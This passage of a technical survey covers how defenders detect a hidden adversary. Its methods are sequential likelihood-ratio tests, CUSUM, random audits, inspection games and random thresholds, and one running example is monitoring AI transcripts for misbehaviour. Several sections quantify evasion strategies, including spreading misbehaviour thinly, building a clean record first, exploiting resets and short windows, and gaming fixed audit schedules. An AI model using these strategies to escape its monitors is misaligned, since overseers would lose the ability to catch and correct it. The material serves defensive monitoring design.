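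All these rules except the sum test with an estimated variance require knowing the distribution of harmless scores. For Arias-Castro and Wang's rule, the defender needs to know only that harmless scores are symmetric about zero and that misbehaviour raises them. The rule sorts the scores by absolute size, largest first. Sₖ is the number of positive scores among the first k minus the number of negative ones, and the rule raises an alarm when the highest value of Sₖ/√k is too large. It reaches the same boundary as higher criticism when scores are normally distributed, but works poorly when there are very few acts of misbehaviour. For example, if 16 acts occupy the top 16 places, S₁₆/√16 is 4, while harmless pools of a million typically give a highest value of about 2.3, with deviations of around 2.

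### How much the adversary gains from the defender's ignorance

The adversary chooses a point (β, r) and the defender chooses a rule. If the defender knew the point, the likelihood ratio would detect everything above the boundary and nothing below it. Higher criticism does the same when the defender doesn't know the point. In very large pools, the adversary therefore can't evade detection at any additional combinations of rate and strength by keeping the rate secret or changing it between pools. In finite pools, doing so does help the adversary, because the threshold rises from 1.64 to around 3 standard deviations, as described earlier.

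The adversary can choose any point below the boundary, and the best one depends on its aim. If harm is proportional to the total strength of all acts, the adversary does best by spreading that strength over many faint acts. In a pool of a million, the boundary allows a total strength of about 31 with 10 acts, 215 with 100, 590 with 500 and 1,000 with 10,000. If an act is useful to the adversary only at a strength of 2.15 or more, the adversary is limited to about 100 acts. At this pool size, both the boundary and these figures are too favourable to the defender.

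The adversary also has to scatter its acts, because clustered acts are easier to detect. Kou and Walther study misbehaviour that falls in blocks of neighbouring instances, such as consecutive orders from one account. If 500 acts in a million fall in one unbroken run, a rule that scans all runs can detect them at a strength of about 0.17, compared with 1.18 when they are scattered. Kou and Walther build versions of higher criticism and Berk-Jones that scan for blocks of every length, and prove that both still reach the ordinary boundary when there are no blocks.

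For an adversary that needs only one act, the boundary is √(2 log n), which is 4.3 in a pool of 10,000, 5.3 in a million and 6.4 in a billion. A larger pool makes the act slightly harder to detect, because the extra scores add no evidence about it and raise the highest harmless score.

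## Does spreading misbehaviour over time defeat the combined evidence?

So far the defender has collected a whole pool of transcripts and judged it once. In much monitoring, though, transcripts keep arriving, and the defender can raise an alarm after any of them. An adversary gains nothing by spreading out its misbehaviour when the defender judges a single pool and adds up all the evidence. When monitoring is continuous, the adversary still can't escape detection forever, but spreading out its misbehaviour lets it do more harm before it is caught.

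Over a fixed period of a year, a hundred harmful transcripts raise the expected number of alerts by 49 whether they fall in one week or are spread across twelve months. Similarly, how a thief divides a stolen total between accounting periods makes no difference to the sum test. A longer period helps the adversary only because it makes the pool larger, and the number of harmful acts that can go undetected grows as the square root of the pool's size.

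Waiting until the end to decide makes sense when timing doesn't affect the payoffs, because a later decision uses more information. For monitoring that has no end, where later detection is worse for the inspector, *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) evaluates a rule by its average waiting times until an alarm instead of its two error probabilities.

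### Checking after every transcript

A company cannot simply repeat a one-off test, because false alarms accumulate. If it tests each day's 10,000 transcripts with a false-alarm probability of 5%, it has a 99% chance of at least one false alarm within 90 days. Testing a running total after every transcript also fails, because even if every transcript is harmless, random variation will eventually push the count of alerts above its expected value by any fixed number of standard deviations.

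The likelihood ratio Λ does allow continuous checks. Suppose the company tests for a misbehaviour rate of 1%. Each alert then multiplies Λ by 1.49 and each non-alert multiplies it by 0.99505. If every transcript is harmless, the average factor is

0.01 × 1.49 + 0.99 × 0.99505 = 1.

Λ therefore behaves like the wealth of a gambler who starts with €1 and makes only fair bets. If the gambler had more than a 1% chance of ever reaching €100, a plan to stop there would give an average wealth above €1, which fair bets cannot produce. By the same reasoning, if the company checks Λ after every transcript and raises an alarm when Λ reaches 1/α, the probability that it *ever* raises a false alarm is at most α. Jean Ville proved this inequality in 1939.

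The company must also choose a rate to test for, unless it computes Λ for 20 rates, each double the one before, and uses the average of the 20 ratios. An average of fair bets is still a fair bet, so the guarantee still holds. In the worst case, only one ratio contributes to the average, so it must reach 20/α instead of 1/α. With α = 1%, its natural logarithm must reach 7.6 instead of 4.6.

### How much harm comes before the alarm?

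When an adversary misbehaves at rate ε, each instance adds D ≈ ε²χ²/2 to log Λ on average, where χ² measures how strongly the monitor separates harmful from harmless instances. The alarm comes when log Λ reaches log(1/α), so the average wait is about

log(1/α) / D ≈ 2 log(1/α) / (ε²χ²) instances.

The adversary misbehaves in a share ε of these, which gives

2 log(1/α) / (εχ²) acts before the alarm.

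The wait grows as 1/ε², and the number of acts grows as 1/ε. The table applies these formulas to the running example, with χ² = 24.3 and α = 1%, for a company that handles 10,000 transcripts a day.

| Misbehaviour rate | Transcripts before the alarm | Acts before the alarm | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 4,000 | 40 | 10 hours |
| 0.1% | about 380,000 | 380 | 38 days |
| 0.01% | about 38 million | 3,800 | 10 years |

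The formula assumes that ε is small, that the test uses the right rate, and that nobody confirms an act by reading a flagged transcript. It also ignores the small amount by which Λ overshoots its threshold. At a rate of 1%, the formula gives an average wait of 3,800 transcripts, or 4,400 with the exact value of D. Individual waits have a standard deviation of about 3,000 transcripts. If the company doesn't know the rate and averages over 20 candidate rates, the wait is up to about 65% longer, plus up to an eighth more if the true rate lies between two candidates.

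A better rule would not remove the 1/ε factor. Any rule that is certain to detect the misbehaviour eventually, and has a lifetime false-alarm probability of at most α, needs at least log(1/α) of evidence on average. At an average of D per instance, gathering that much evidence takes log(1/α)/D instances, the same time as before.

An adversary that misbehaves less often does more total harm before detection, but takes longer to do it. Halving the rate doubles the number of acts before detection and quadruples the time to detection. The delay matters most to an adversary that needs to commit a certain number of acts. To commit k acts by the average time of detection, it needs about k²χ²/(2 log(1/α)) transcripts. At the company's pace, that takes less than 3 days for 100 acts, about 260 days for 1,000 and about 72 years for 10,000.

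An adversary that values later acts less has a best rate of misbehaviour. If an act loses half its value with each year of delay, and we assume detection always takes the average time for a given rate, the best rate is about 0.024%, or 2.4 acts a day. Detection then takes about 660 days, and the acts before it are worth as much as 900 immediate ones. If the value halves every month, the best rate rises to 0.08% and the total value falls to that of about 260 immediate acts. A company that rotates its passwords or retires a model after a few months can therefore limit the harm without improving its monitor.

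### Good records, resets and short windows

An adversary can delay detection by Λ if it behaves well first. When the test is tuned to a misbehaviour rate of 1%, log Λ falls by about 0.00092 for each harmless transcript, so after ten days of good behaviour (100,000 transcripts) it is near −92. If the adversary then misbehaves in 1% of transcripts, log Λ reaches the alarm level only after another 92,000 transcripts, 920 of them misbehaviour. An adversary that misbehaves at the same rate from the first day triggers the alarm after 44 acts.

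The usual remedy, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, is to reset the total to zero whenever it turns negative:

Rₜ = max(0, Rₜ₋₁ + log-likelihood ratio of instance t).

This rule, called *CUSUM* for "cumulative sum", works like starting a new test at every transcript and raising an alarm as soon as any of these tests passes the threshold. Good behaviour therefore no longer builds up credit against later misbehaviour. However, a false alarm is now certain to happen eventually, so the defender can't guarantee a lifetime false-alarm probability α and instead sets N, the average number of harmless instances between false alarms.

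*Quickest detection* is the search for rules that react soonest after a change. *Quickest Detection of Adversarial Attacks Against Correlated Equilibria* (Kazari, Kanellopoulos and Dán, 2025) builds on a theorem that Gary Lorden proved in 1971. Lorden's theorem shows how to turn any suitable open-ended test with a lifetime false-alarm probability of 1/N into a rule that averages at least N instances between false alarms. The rule's delay in detecting misbehaviour is about log N / D, whenever the misbehaviour starts, and no rule does better in the limit of large N.

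Suppose the company accepts one false alarm in 10 million transcripts, or about one every 1,000 days. An adversary that misbehaves in 1% of transcripts is then caught after about 8,000 transcripts, having committed about 80 acts. This estimate uses a closer approximation than the formula, which is too cautious here and gives about 15,000 transcripts. The 80 acts are nearly twice the harm from an adversary that starts on the first day and faces a test without resets, but less than a tenth of the harm from one that builds a good record first.

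Resets also erase evidence of slow misbehaviour. In a CUSUM tuned to a misbehaviour rate of 1%, alerts raise the total more than non-alerts lower it, on average, only if the true rate is above about 0.47%. If the adversary stays below that rate, the total keeps returning to zero, and an alarm comes only after an unusual run of alerts. The company can run several CUSUMs tuned to different rates, but it has to divide the permitted false alarms among them.

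**Short windows** lose even more. Suppose the company judges each day's transcripts separately, carrying no evidence over to the next day, with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm each day. This also produces about one false alarm every 1,000 days. An adversary that commits 10 acts a day has only about a 0.5% chance of being caught each day, so it lasts about 200 days and commits about 2,000 acts. A CUSUM tuned to this rate would raise an alarm after about 32 days and 320 acts. At 100 acts a day, judging each day separately works almost as well as the CUSUM because it usually raises an alarm on the first day.

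A window therefore has to be about as long as detection takes at the lowest rate of misbehaviour the defender cares about. Kazari and colleagues total the evidence over the last k rounds, for every k up to a maximum. That maximum is the threshold divided by the evidence per round from the mildest attack they consider. With a threshold of log N, a company that cares about a rate of 0.1% would need to look back over about 1.35 million transcripts, or 135 days.

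### An operator who can stop halfway

An adversary that spreads its misbehaviour over time can also stop partway through. In Avenhaus and Zamir's two-period version of the nuclear accounting game, the operator can abandon the diversion after seeing the first balance, and the inspector can raise an alarm after either period. Each unit of material that disappears in the first period adds *d* to the inspector's loss, unless the inspector raises the alarm at the end of that period.

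In the equilibrium they computed, the operator either complies throughout or takes a fixed share in the first period and completes the diversion if there is no alarm. The next table shows how this equilibrium changes with d. The critical total and the standard deviation of each balance are both 1, and errors in the two balances have a correlation of −0.6. The inspector loses 1 from an undetected diversion and 0.8 from an exposed one, and the operator loses 2 from any alarm.

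| Extra loss d | First balance that triggers an alarm | Share taken in period 1 | False alarm | Miss | Cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.28 | 50% | 8% | 61% | 61% |
| 0.2 | 2.27 | 44% | 9% | 61% | 60% |
| 0.6 | 1.72 | 32% | 11% | 60% | 59% |

The more the inspector values early detection, the sooner it raises an alarm and the more the operator postpones. Both strategies change considerably, but the probabilities of a false alarm, a miss and cheating barely change. When d is 0.05, the inspector's second-period test uses the plain sum of the two balances, but when d is 0.6, it gives the first balance only 0.83 times the weight of the second. If the operator's penalty is only 0.4, the operator postpones much more, and the share it takes in the first period falls from 36% to 7% as d rises from 0.05 to 0.6.

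The operator never stops halfway because the inspector can anticipate it. The operator would want to stop only after a high first balance. If the operator were sure to take nothing more after such a balance, the inspector would have no reason to delay the alarm until the second period and incur the extra loss. The inspector would raise the alarm at once, ending the game before the operator could stop.

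Avenhaus and Zamir prove that the operator cannot always take the same amount in the first period, and conjecture that every equilibrium has the simple form above. The result also depends on their payoff model, in which taking less than the critical total is worth nothing to the operator, and an alarm does the operator the same harm however much has been taken. A fraudster who keeps the proceeds of every successful order has much more to gain from stopping when evidence starts to accumulate.

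### Does it help to react to past readings?

An adversary could also stay active and adjust each act to the scores so far. Brandão, Harrow and colleagues (2013) proved in *Adversarial hypothesis testing and a quantum Stein's Lemma for restricted measurements* that, for a certain class of problems, adapting in this way gives no lasting advantage.

The setup has two sets of probability distributions. For monitoring, one set can contain every distribution of scores that counts as harmless, and the other every distribution that the adversary can produce while it misbehaves. Before each instance, the adversary sees all earlier scores and picks any distribution from its set. The distribution of harmless scores may also change between instances, as long as it stays within the harmless set. Both sets must be closed and *convex*, which means that any random mixture of two members is also a member.

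Let D\* be the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from a distribution in the misbehaviour set to one in the harmless set. If the defender keeps the probability of a miss below a fixed level, the lowest possible false-alarm probability falls roughly as exp(−nD\*), where n is the number of instances. An adversary can hold the defender to this exponent by repeating the distribution that is hardest to detect, and reacting to past scores cannot lower the exponent further.

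The defender achieves this with an ordinary likelihood-ratio test between the closest pair of distributions, one from each set. The proof depends on two properties of that pair:

- Whichever distribution the adversary picks from the misbehaviour set, the log-likelihood ratio rises by at least D\* on average.
- Whichever distribution the scores follow in the harmless set, the likelihood ratio is multiplied by at most 1 on average.

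Both properties hold at every step, whatever happened before, so the adversary cannot break them through any sequence of choices. Brandão and colleagues apply the second property after a fixed number of instances. This second property is also the fair-bet property that makes continuous checks safe, except that it allows bets that are worse than fair.

A coin example shows why the sets must be convex. If one side may use any coin with a probability of heads up to 1/3, and the other any coin from 2/3 upwards, the problem is no harder than telling a 1/3 coin from a 2/3 coin. But suppose the adversary has only two coins, 1/3 and 2/3, and the defender must tell them from a fair coin. The adversary can pick one of its coins at random before every toss, which makes the results indistinguishable from those of a fair coin. The defender has to include such mixtures in the misbehaviour set before computing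 D\*, and in this example they make D\* zero. The loophole in the square-root law for an adversary with two kinds of harmful transcript works in the same way.

The theorem also gives no protection against an adversary that can behave harmlessly on some days. Harmless behaviour then belongs to its set, so the two sets overlap and D\* is again zero. The defender needs the adversary to misbehave by some minimum amount in every instance or, if it can pause, over the whole period. With plain alerts and a fixed period, a minimum total is enough to fix the expected evidence, because each harmful transcript raises the expected log Λ by the same amount on any day. D\* describes only the rate at which errors shrink, so an adversary that reacts may still do somewhat better in a short contest.

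The adversary can do better if a reading reveals how many inspections remain. *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time* (Rothenstein and Zamir, 2002) describes a game in which the inspector can make one unannounced inspection during the year, at a time of its choice, and a perfect check follows at the end. The damage is proportional to how long a violation lasts. The inspection misses an existing violation with probability β and raises a false alarm with probability α if there is none. The operator notices the inspection only if it raises an alarm. After a false alarm, the operator knows there will be no more inspections until the year-end check, so it violates at once.

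In equilibrium, the average duration of the violation, as a share of the year, is

[α + (1 − β)(1 − α)^((1 − β + α)/α)] / (1 − β + α).

With a perfect inspection, the duration is 1/e, or about 36.8%. In this model, false alarms harm the inspector only by changing how the operator behaves, so any increase they cause measures the effect of that reaction. A false alarm rate α of 5% raises the duration only to 37.2%, and an α of 20% raises it to 38.5%. Missed violations matter far more, since a miss rate β of 20% with no false alarms raises it to 44.9%.

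### A detector with little memory

The tests so far keep a running total with unlimited precision. *Memory Constrained Adversarial Hypothesis Testing* (Managoli and Prabhakaran, 2026) studies a detector that can remember only which of S states it is in. After each score, the detector updates its state by fixed rules that may involve chance, and its current state determines its verdict. The adversary sees all past scores and states before it chooses the next distribution. It must choose from a closed convex set, as in the theorem of Brandão and colleagues.

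A simple detector of this kind is a counter with a top and a bottom. An alert moves it up one step, and a non-alert moves it down one step with a small probability. The top signals misbehaviour and the bottom signals harmlessness. The counter becomes unlikely to move once it reaches either end, so it spends nearly all its time at one end or the other.

For a pair of distributions, one harmless and one harmful, find the score that most favours misbehaviour and the score that most favours harmlessness. Multiply their two likelihood ratios, and let R be the smallest product over all such pairs. The measure of error is the share of time that the verdict is wrong in the long run, in the worse of the two cases. Managoli and Prabhakaran prove that for the best detector with S states this error lies between

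1 / (1 + √(Rˢ⁻¹)) and 1 / (1 + √(C Rˢ⁻²)),

where C is a constant between 1 and R. The upper bound for S + 1 states is never above the lower bound for S states. Since the lower bound holds even for an adversary that ignores the past, full knowledge of the scores and of the detector's memory is worth at most one extra state to the adversary.

The two bounds coincide in many problems, including the one with plain alerts. If misbehaviour always has a rate of at least 1%, then R = (0.0149/0.01) × (0.99/0.9851), or about 1.50. A detector with 8 states is then wrong about 20% of the time, no matter how many transcripts it processes. Lowering the error rate to 1% takes 24 states. The same error rate takes 192 states if the minimum rate of misbehaviour is 0.1%, and about 1,860 if it is 0.01%. Rarer misbehaviour therefore requires more memory, but 1,860 states still fit into 11 bits.

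Limited memory is thus a weak reason to expect a computer to miss slow misbehaviour. Time is the harder limit, and these bounds leave it out. The counter reaches its low error only because it hardly ever leaves the two end states, so it may take extremely long to respond to a change. The bounds also depend on the rules being fixed. According to earlier results that Managoli and Prabhakaran cite, three states are enough to make errors arbitrarily rare if the rules can change over time, because the clock then replaces some of the memory.

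### Trading harm against detectability

In all these results, the adversary's options are fixed in advance. Kazari and colleagues let the adversary choose how harmful each round is, and derive the best trade-off between harm and detection. In their game, players repeatedly receive recommendations from a trusted source, such as routes from a navigation service. At some point, an adversary starts altering the recommendations to hurt one player, who sees only its own payoffs and wants to detect the attack quickly.

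For a given divergence from normal payoffs, the most damaging attack changes the normal probability π(u) of each payoff u to one proportional to

π(u) exp(−θu).

It makes every low payoff somewhat more likely and every high payoff somewhat less likely, instead of forcing the worst outcome now and then. A larger θ does more harm per round and is easier to detect. If x is the average harm per round and σ² the variance of the normal payoffs, the divergence for small x is about x²/(2σ²). The detection delay is then about 2σ² log N / x² rounds, and the total harm before detection is about

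2σ² log N / x.

This is the same pattern as in the transcripts, with harm per round in place of the misbehaviour rate. Kazari and colleagues note that, without a time limit, the adversary would make the harm per round vanishingly small and the delay endless, so they require a minimum harm per round. As the penalty for a false alarm grows without limit, the adversary then maximises its guaranteed payoff by choosing exactly that minimum.

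In a small game with an average payoff of 6.08 and a minimum harm of 0.5 a round, the formula predicts a detection delay of about 600 rounds and total harm of about 300 when false alarms come once in 50,000 rounds. In simulations, the mildest attack took around 500 rounds to detect and did about 250 in total harm to the player. Stronger attacks of the same form, and an attack chosen at random, were detected sooner and did less total harm. The rule also limited the damage in a traffic game with 528 players on a model of the Sioux Falls road network, where the normal recommendations could be computed only approximately.

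One way to choose the minimum is to divide the total loss the player can tolerate by the number of rounds they expect to play. In the example, a player who expects 500 rounds and can tolerate a loss of 250 can set it at 0.5 per round. A milder attack may go unnoticed, but it will cause a loss of less than 250 in total. If a defender has no end date, no minimum is safe, because an attack below it can continue indefinitely.

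The defender's guarantee is narrower than the adversary's. It covers only attacks of the exponential form above, and Kazari and colleagues point out that an adversary who knows the detection rule might do more harm with a different attack. Their adversary can choose when to start based on past payoffs, but must then use the same distribution in every round. The game therefore doesn't cover an attacker that alternates between harmful and harmless periods to exploit the resets.

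## When do random audits and random thresholds help?

Alerts are only statistical evidence, because harmless transcripts trigger them too, but an audit can settle whether a transcript is harmful. Suppose a company's reviewers recognise every harmful transcript they read and never mistake a harmless one for harmful. If they read a random 5% of all transcripts, they catch each act of misbehaviour with probability p = 5%.

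An adversary that carries on until an audit catches it completes exactly j acts with probability (1 − p)ʲp. On average it completes

(1 − p)/p

acts, which is 19 at p = 5%. The misbehaviour rate does not appear in this formula, so the adversary gains nothing by slowing down except time. (When the company relied on alerts alone, misbehaving a tenth as often allowed ten times as much harm.) At one act a day, audits catch the adversary after about 20 days, compared with about ten years for the running test on alerts. The price is 500 audits a day in a company that handles 10,000 transcripts.

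Some adversaries keep their gains only if nobody ever catches them. Their expected gain from k acts is k(1 − p)ᵏ. One more act raises it as long as k is below (1 − p)/p, so the best number of acts is about 1/p. At p = 5%, 19 and 20 acts are equally good. Both give an expected gain of about 7.2, and the adversary escapes a little more than a third of the time. Auditing 10% of transcripts instead of 5% roughly halves the highest expected gain, to about 3.5. But an adversary that needs only one act still escapes 95% of the time when p is 5%.

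The company can use its alerts to direct the audits. On a normal day, its monitor alerts on about 100 harmless transcripts and half of the harmful ones. Suppose the reviewers read every alert and use their other 400 audits on a random sample of the rest. They then catch an ordinary harmful act with a probability of about 52%, so the adversary completes fewer than one on average before being caught. Following up the alerts only slightly weakens protection against an adversary that knows a way to misbehave without ever triggering an alert. The 400 random audits still catch each of its acts with a probability of 4%, so it completes about 24 on average, compared with 19 if all 500 audits were random.

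Auditing a random 5% of transcripts is better at catching an adversary who commits many acts in one day than auditing every transcript from a random 5% of days, though the average workload is the same. An adversary who commits 20 acts in one day escapes 36% of the time if the company draws transcripts separately, and 95% of the time if it draws whole days.

### When can an adversary exploit a fixed rule?

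If the reviewers read every twentieth transcript instead of a random 5%, they catch as many acts by an adversary that ignores the schedule, but an adversary that can count transcripts and choose where to misbehave avoids review completely.

The loss is easiest to calculate with two kinds of act. Suppose one does 3 units of harm and the other does 1, and the reviewers have time to check only one kind each day. Checking an act prevents its harm. The table shows the expected harm for each choice.

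| What the reviewers check | Adversary commits the act worth 3 | Adversary commits the act worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always the larger act | 0 | 1 |
| Always the smaller act | 3 | 0 |
| The larger act with probability 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |

The best fixed rule is to check the larger act every day, which allows a harm of 1 because the adversary switches to the smaller act. Checking the larger act with probability 3/4 lowers the expected harm to 3/4, whichever act the adversary chooses. No other plan can guarantee less, because an adversary who commits the larger act a quarter of the time and the smaller act otherwise causes an expected harm of 3/4 whatever the reviewers check.

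If the two acts do harms of H and h, the best probability of checking the larger one is H/(H + h), and the expected loss is Hh/(H + h). Randomising helps most when the acts are equally harmful, because it then halves the loss. If the harms are 100 and 1, it lowers the loss only from 1 to 0.99. In the example, a third kind of act that did half a unit of harm would need no checks, since the adversary can already expect to do 3/4 of a unit with either of the other two.

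A fixed rule is therefore a problem when the adversary can learn it, the defender cannot check everything, and the rule leaves the adversary an option nearly as good as the one it blocks. As with the two storerooms, choosing at random removes the advantage of knowing the rule, as long as the draw stays secret.

### Inspections in limited supply

An inspector with only a few inspections also has to decide when to use them. Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation studied this problem for arms-control treaties in 1962. In *On the Inspection Game*, Ferguson and Melolidakis describe it as a contest between a customs inspector and a smuggler. The inspector has a fixed number of inspections to use over a larger number of nights. The smuggler sees each inspection as it happens and may try to bring in one load. Using the last inspection early makes every later night safe for the smuggler, but waiting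 risks letting the load in first.

The smallest case has two nights and one inspection. Suppose the inspector loses 1 if the load gets through and gains 1 for catching it, and neither player gains or loses if the smuggler stays at home. The inspector's payoffs on the first night are as follows.

| | Smuggler waits | Smuggler acts tonight |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect tonight | −1 | 1 |
| Save the inspection | 0 | −1 |

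The top-left payoff is −1 because the smuggler can safely bring in the load on the second night. The payoff below it is 0 because the smuggler stays at home, knowing that the inspector will inspect on the second night. With either fixed plan, the inspector can lose 1. If the inspector inspects on the first night with probability p, the average payoff is −p against a smuggler who waits and p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 against one who acts at once. The two are equal at p = 1/3, where the inspector's average loss is 1/3. The smuggler also acts on the first night with probability 1/3.

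Bernhard von Stengel's *Recursive Inspection Games* lets the smuggler attempt several violations, at most one in each period. The game ends when the inspector catches a violation, but the smuggler keeps the gains from earlier successes. The violations may differ in value; for example, the most valuable might be the theft that completes the material for a nuclear bomb.

In this version, after a night without an inspection, the inspector does not know whether a load got through, and therefore does not know how many more the smuggler plans. For example, there could be three nights, one inspection and up to two loads, with the same payoffs as before.

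| | Smuggler waits | Smuggler acts tonight |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect tonight | −2 | 1 |
| Save the inspection | −1/3 | −1 − 1/3 |

If the inspector inspects and finds nothing, both remaining nights are free, which costs 2. If the inspector saves the inspection, two nights and one inspection remain, and that game is worth −1/3. (Planning two more loads does not help the smuggler there, because only one of the two nights can be free of inspection.) If a load gets through tonight, the inspector loses a further 1. The smuggler's two options cost the inspector the same when

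−2p − (1 − p)/3 = p − 4(1 − p)/3,

which gives p = 1/4 and an average loss of 3/4. The smuggler acts on the first night with probability 5/12.

Now suppose the smuggler has only one load. The entries −2 and −1 − 1/3 both become −1, and the average loss falls to 1/2, but p is still 1/4. If the inspector saves the inspection, they should inspect on the second night with probability 1/3, whether or not a load has already got through. So the inspector can follow the best plan without knowing what happened on nights without an inspection.

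Von Stengel proves this for any number of periods, inspections and violations. With n periods and m inspections left, the inspector should inspect with probability

p = s(n − 1, m − 1) / s(n, m), where s(n, m) = Σ C(n, i) bᵐ⁻ⁱ for i from 0 to m.

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i periods out of n, and b is the penalty for a violation divided by what the violation would have gained. The formula does not depend on the number of planned violations. The result requires b to be the same for every violation. If every violation carried the same penalty but some were worth more, the best inspection probability would depend on how far the violator had got through the planned violations. Von Stengel found no simple intuition for the result and considers the algebra of the proof the best explanation so far.

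If there is no penalty beyond ending the game (b = 0), the formula becomes p = m/n, so every choice of m periods is equally likely, as in ordinary random sampling. With 20 nights, one inspection and as many loads as the smuggler likes, the smuggler gets 9.5 loads through on average, either by acting every night until the inspection or by waiting for it and acting every night afterwards. A fixed number of inspections on random dates is better here than an independent draw each night. With a 5% chance of inspection each night, the inspector would still make one inspection on average, but about 12 loads would get through, because 36% of the time there would be no inspection at all.

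If b is positive, a single inspection should be 1 + b times as likely on the last night as on any other night. A smuggler can wait to see whether the inspection has already happened, and risks nothing by doing so. The higher probability of inspection on the last night makes waiting less attractive.

The best timing changes again if the game continues after the inspector catches someone. Ferguson and Melolidakis consider a firm that must get rid of 20 truckloads of toxic waste over 20 days, one a day. Legal disposal costs half as much as the fine for dumping, and the inspector can make only one inspection. The inspector should use it with probability 1/2 each day, starting on the first, until it is gone, rather than save it as a threat. While the inspection remains available, dumping a load has the same expected cost for the firm as disposing of it legally. The benefit is small, since this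 plan costs the firm almost exactly one fine on average, compared with 0.975 of a fine if the inspector picked a day uniformly at random.

**Violations that continue** until someone finds them pose another timing problem. *Minimax Policies for Unobservable Inspections* studies an inspector who has a fixed number of inspections and a loss that grows with the delay before discovery. The best policy is random, and a single random number is enough to set the whole schedule. With one inspection during the year and a perfect check at the end, a violator who knows the inspection date can start at the beginning of the year or just after the inspection, and one of these choices allows at least half a year of violation. Choosing the date at random in the best way lowers this to 36.8% of the year on average, as Rothenstein and Zamir found for perfect inspections.

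**Announcing the odds.** As in the nuclear accounting game, the inspector gains by committing to a rule in advance. In each period, von Stengel's inspector spins a "roulette wheel" whose odds the smuggler can verify. The odds are the same as before, but the smuggler now complies for as long as any inspections remain. Suppose that in the two-night game the inspector loses half a unit even when catching the smuggler, because a violation harms the inspector even if it is caught. Without an announcement, the smuggler acts on the first night with probability 2/3, and the inspector loses 2/3 on average. With an announcement, the smuggler does not act on the first night, and the average loss falls to 1/3.

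### Choosing a cut-off at random

A company that counts alerts has to choose how high a score must be to count as one. Ker analysed this choice in *Batch steganography and the threshold game* (SPIE, *Security, Steganography, and Watermarking of Multimedia Contents IX*, 2007). In the game, a hider divides a message among pictures, and a warden counts the pictures whose scores pass a threshold. Ker considers versions in which one side moves first and versions in which both move at once. The solutions suggest that the hider should either concentrate the message in as few pictures as possible or spread it as widely as possible.

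*A Game-Theoretic Approach to Content-Adaptive Steganography* explains that Ker's choice of payoff prevents a full study of random strategies, so Ker finds the best fixed choice for each side. Schöttle and Böhme (2015), in *Game Theory and Adaptive Steganography*, model a hider who prefers the places in a picture that best suit the message, and a detector who anticipates this. Their simplified model has only one equilibrium, in which both sides randomise with probabilities that depend on how much the possible hiding places differ.

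The earlier pool of 10,000 normal scores shows what a random cut-off can achieve. The adversary needs a total strength of 300, and no act can be stronger than 6. The table gives detection probabilities for a false-alarm probability of 5%.

| Rule | 10,000 acts of strength 0.03 | 50 acts of strength 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Count scores above 0 | 77% | 13% |
| Count scores above 2.33 | 21% | over 99% |
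| Choose one of these counts at random | 52% | 52% |
| Use both counts, each with half the false-alarm budget | at least 67% | over 99% |
| Add up all the scores | 91% | 91% |

The random rule uses the cut-off at 0 with probability 55%. The adversary does best against this rule at one of the two extremes, as Ker's solutions suggest. For example, the adversary would do worse with 300 acts of strength 1, which the random rule detects about 72% of the time.

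Randomising raises the guarantee from 21% to 52%, but a defender who has all the scores can do better without it. The reviewers in the 3-and-1 example had time to check only one kind of act, while a computer can apply both cut-offs to the same scores. Using both counts guarantees at least 67% against these two plans, and the sum test guarantees 91% against any division of the total.

When scores are noisy and vary continuously, some fixed rule guarantees at least as much as any random choice of thresholds. This is because the minimax rule at a saddle point is a likelihood-ratio test, which randomizes only when the ratio exactly equals its threshold, and with such scores that almost never happens. The sum test in nuclear accounting is one such fixed rule. A defender who cannot work out the minimax rule may still gain by choosing at random among simpler rules, though running them all together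 is often better.

### When the adversary controls its own score

The argument for a fixed rule depends on noise, which an adversary can sometimes remove. A fraudster chooses the exact amount of a card payment, so if a bank stops every payment above €200, the fraudster takes €200 each time. The fraudulent orders that clustered just below FraudFox's threshold for investigation fit this pattern.

*Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (Roussillon and Loiseau, 2021) studies a game in which the defender can use any classifier, meaning any rule that labels data as attacks or non-attacks. The attacker chooses the data for each attack, and the defender is penalized for false alarms. In general, this game has equilibria only in mixed strategies.

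Suppose an attack gains u if it passes and costs the attacker c if the defender flags it. If the defender flags it with probability f, the attacker gains u − f(u + c) on average. To hold this to some amount G with as few false alarms as possible, the defender should set

f = (u − G)/(u + c),

or f = 0 if the attack is worth less than G. Every attack worth more than G then earns exactly G on average. In the 3-and-1 example, c is 0 and G is 3/4, so the formula gives probabilities of 3/4 for the larger act and 1/4 for the smaller one, as before.

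To apply this rule, the defender draws a single threshold t uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and flags everything for which f is at least t. If the defender does not know which of several types of attacker it faces, it calculates f for each type and uses the highest value. Roussillon and Loiseau also show how to learn the right values of G from past labelled data, without first estimating how ordinary users behave.

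They illustrate the method with about 285,000 card payments that Europeans made in September 2013, of which 0.172% were fraudulent. They replace the real fraudsters with one who can choose any payment amount and gains that amount only if the payment passes. A false alarm costs the bank a fixed share of the payment. If that share is 0.6%, the bank flags payments of €700 about 90% of the time, which implies that G is about €70. If the share is 7.4%, the bank flags them about 10% of the time.

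A fixed rule could also limit the fraudster to €70 by stopping every payment above that amount. The random rule achieves the same limit but lets half of all legitimate €140 payments through. So in this model, randomising reduces false alarms without letting the fraudster take more.

Raising G by €1 costs the bank €1 for each fraudulent payment but saves 0.6 cents on each legitimate payment above G, because the expected cost of false alarms on a payment of A euros is 0.6% of A − G. G is best set where these two effects cancel, which happens when about 0.172/0.6, or 29%, of legitimate payments are larger than G. The fraudster's best reply is to copy the legitimate payments above G, using the amounts in the same proportions as honest customers do. The likelihood ratio is then at the threshold for all of these payments, so the bank is indifferent between flagging and passing any of them. This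 gives randomness a role here that it doesn't have with noisy scores.

In this model, the attacker chooses the content of each attack but not how often to attack. If fraudsters could halve their share of payments, and the bank adjusted its rule to match, G would rise until only about 14% of legitimate payments were larger, and each attempt would earn more. The formula protects the bank against fraudsters who choose their amounts cleverly, but it still relies on an estimate of the misbehaviour rate.

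### Random thresholds in control systems

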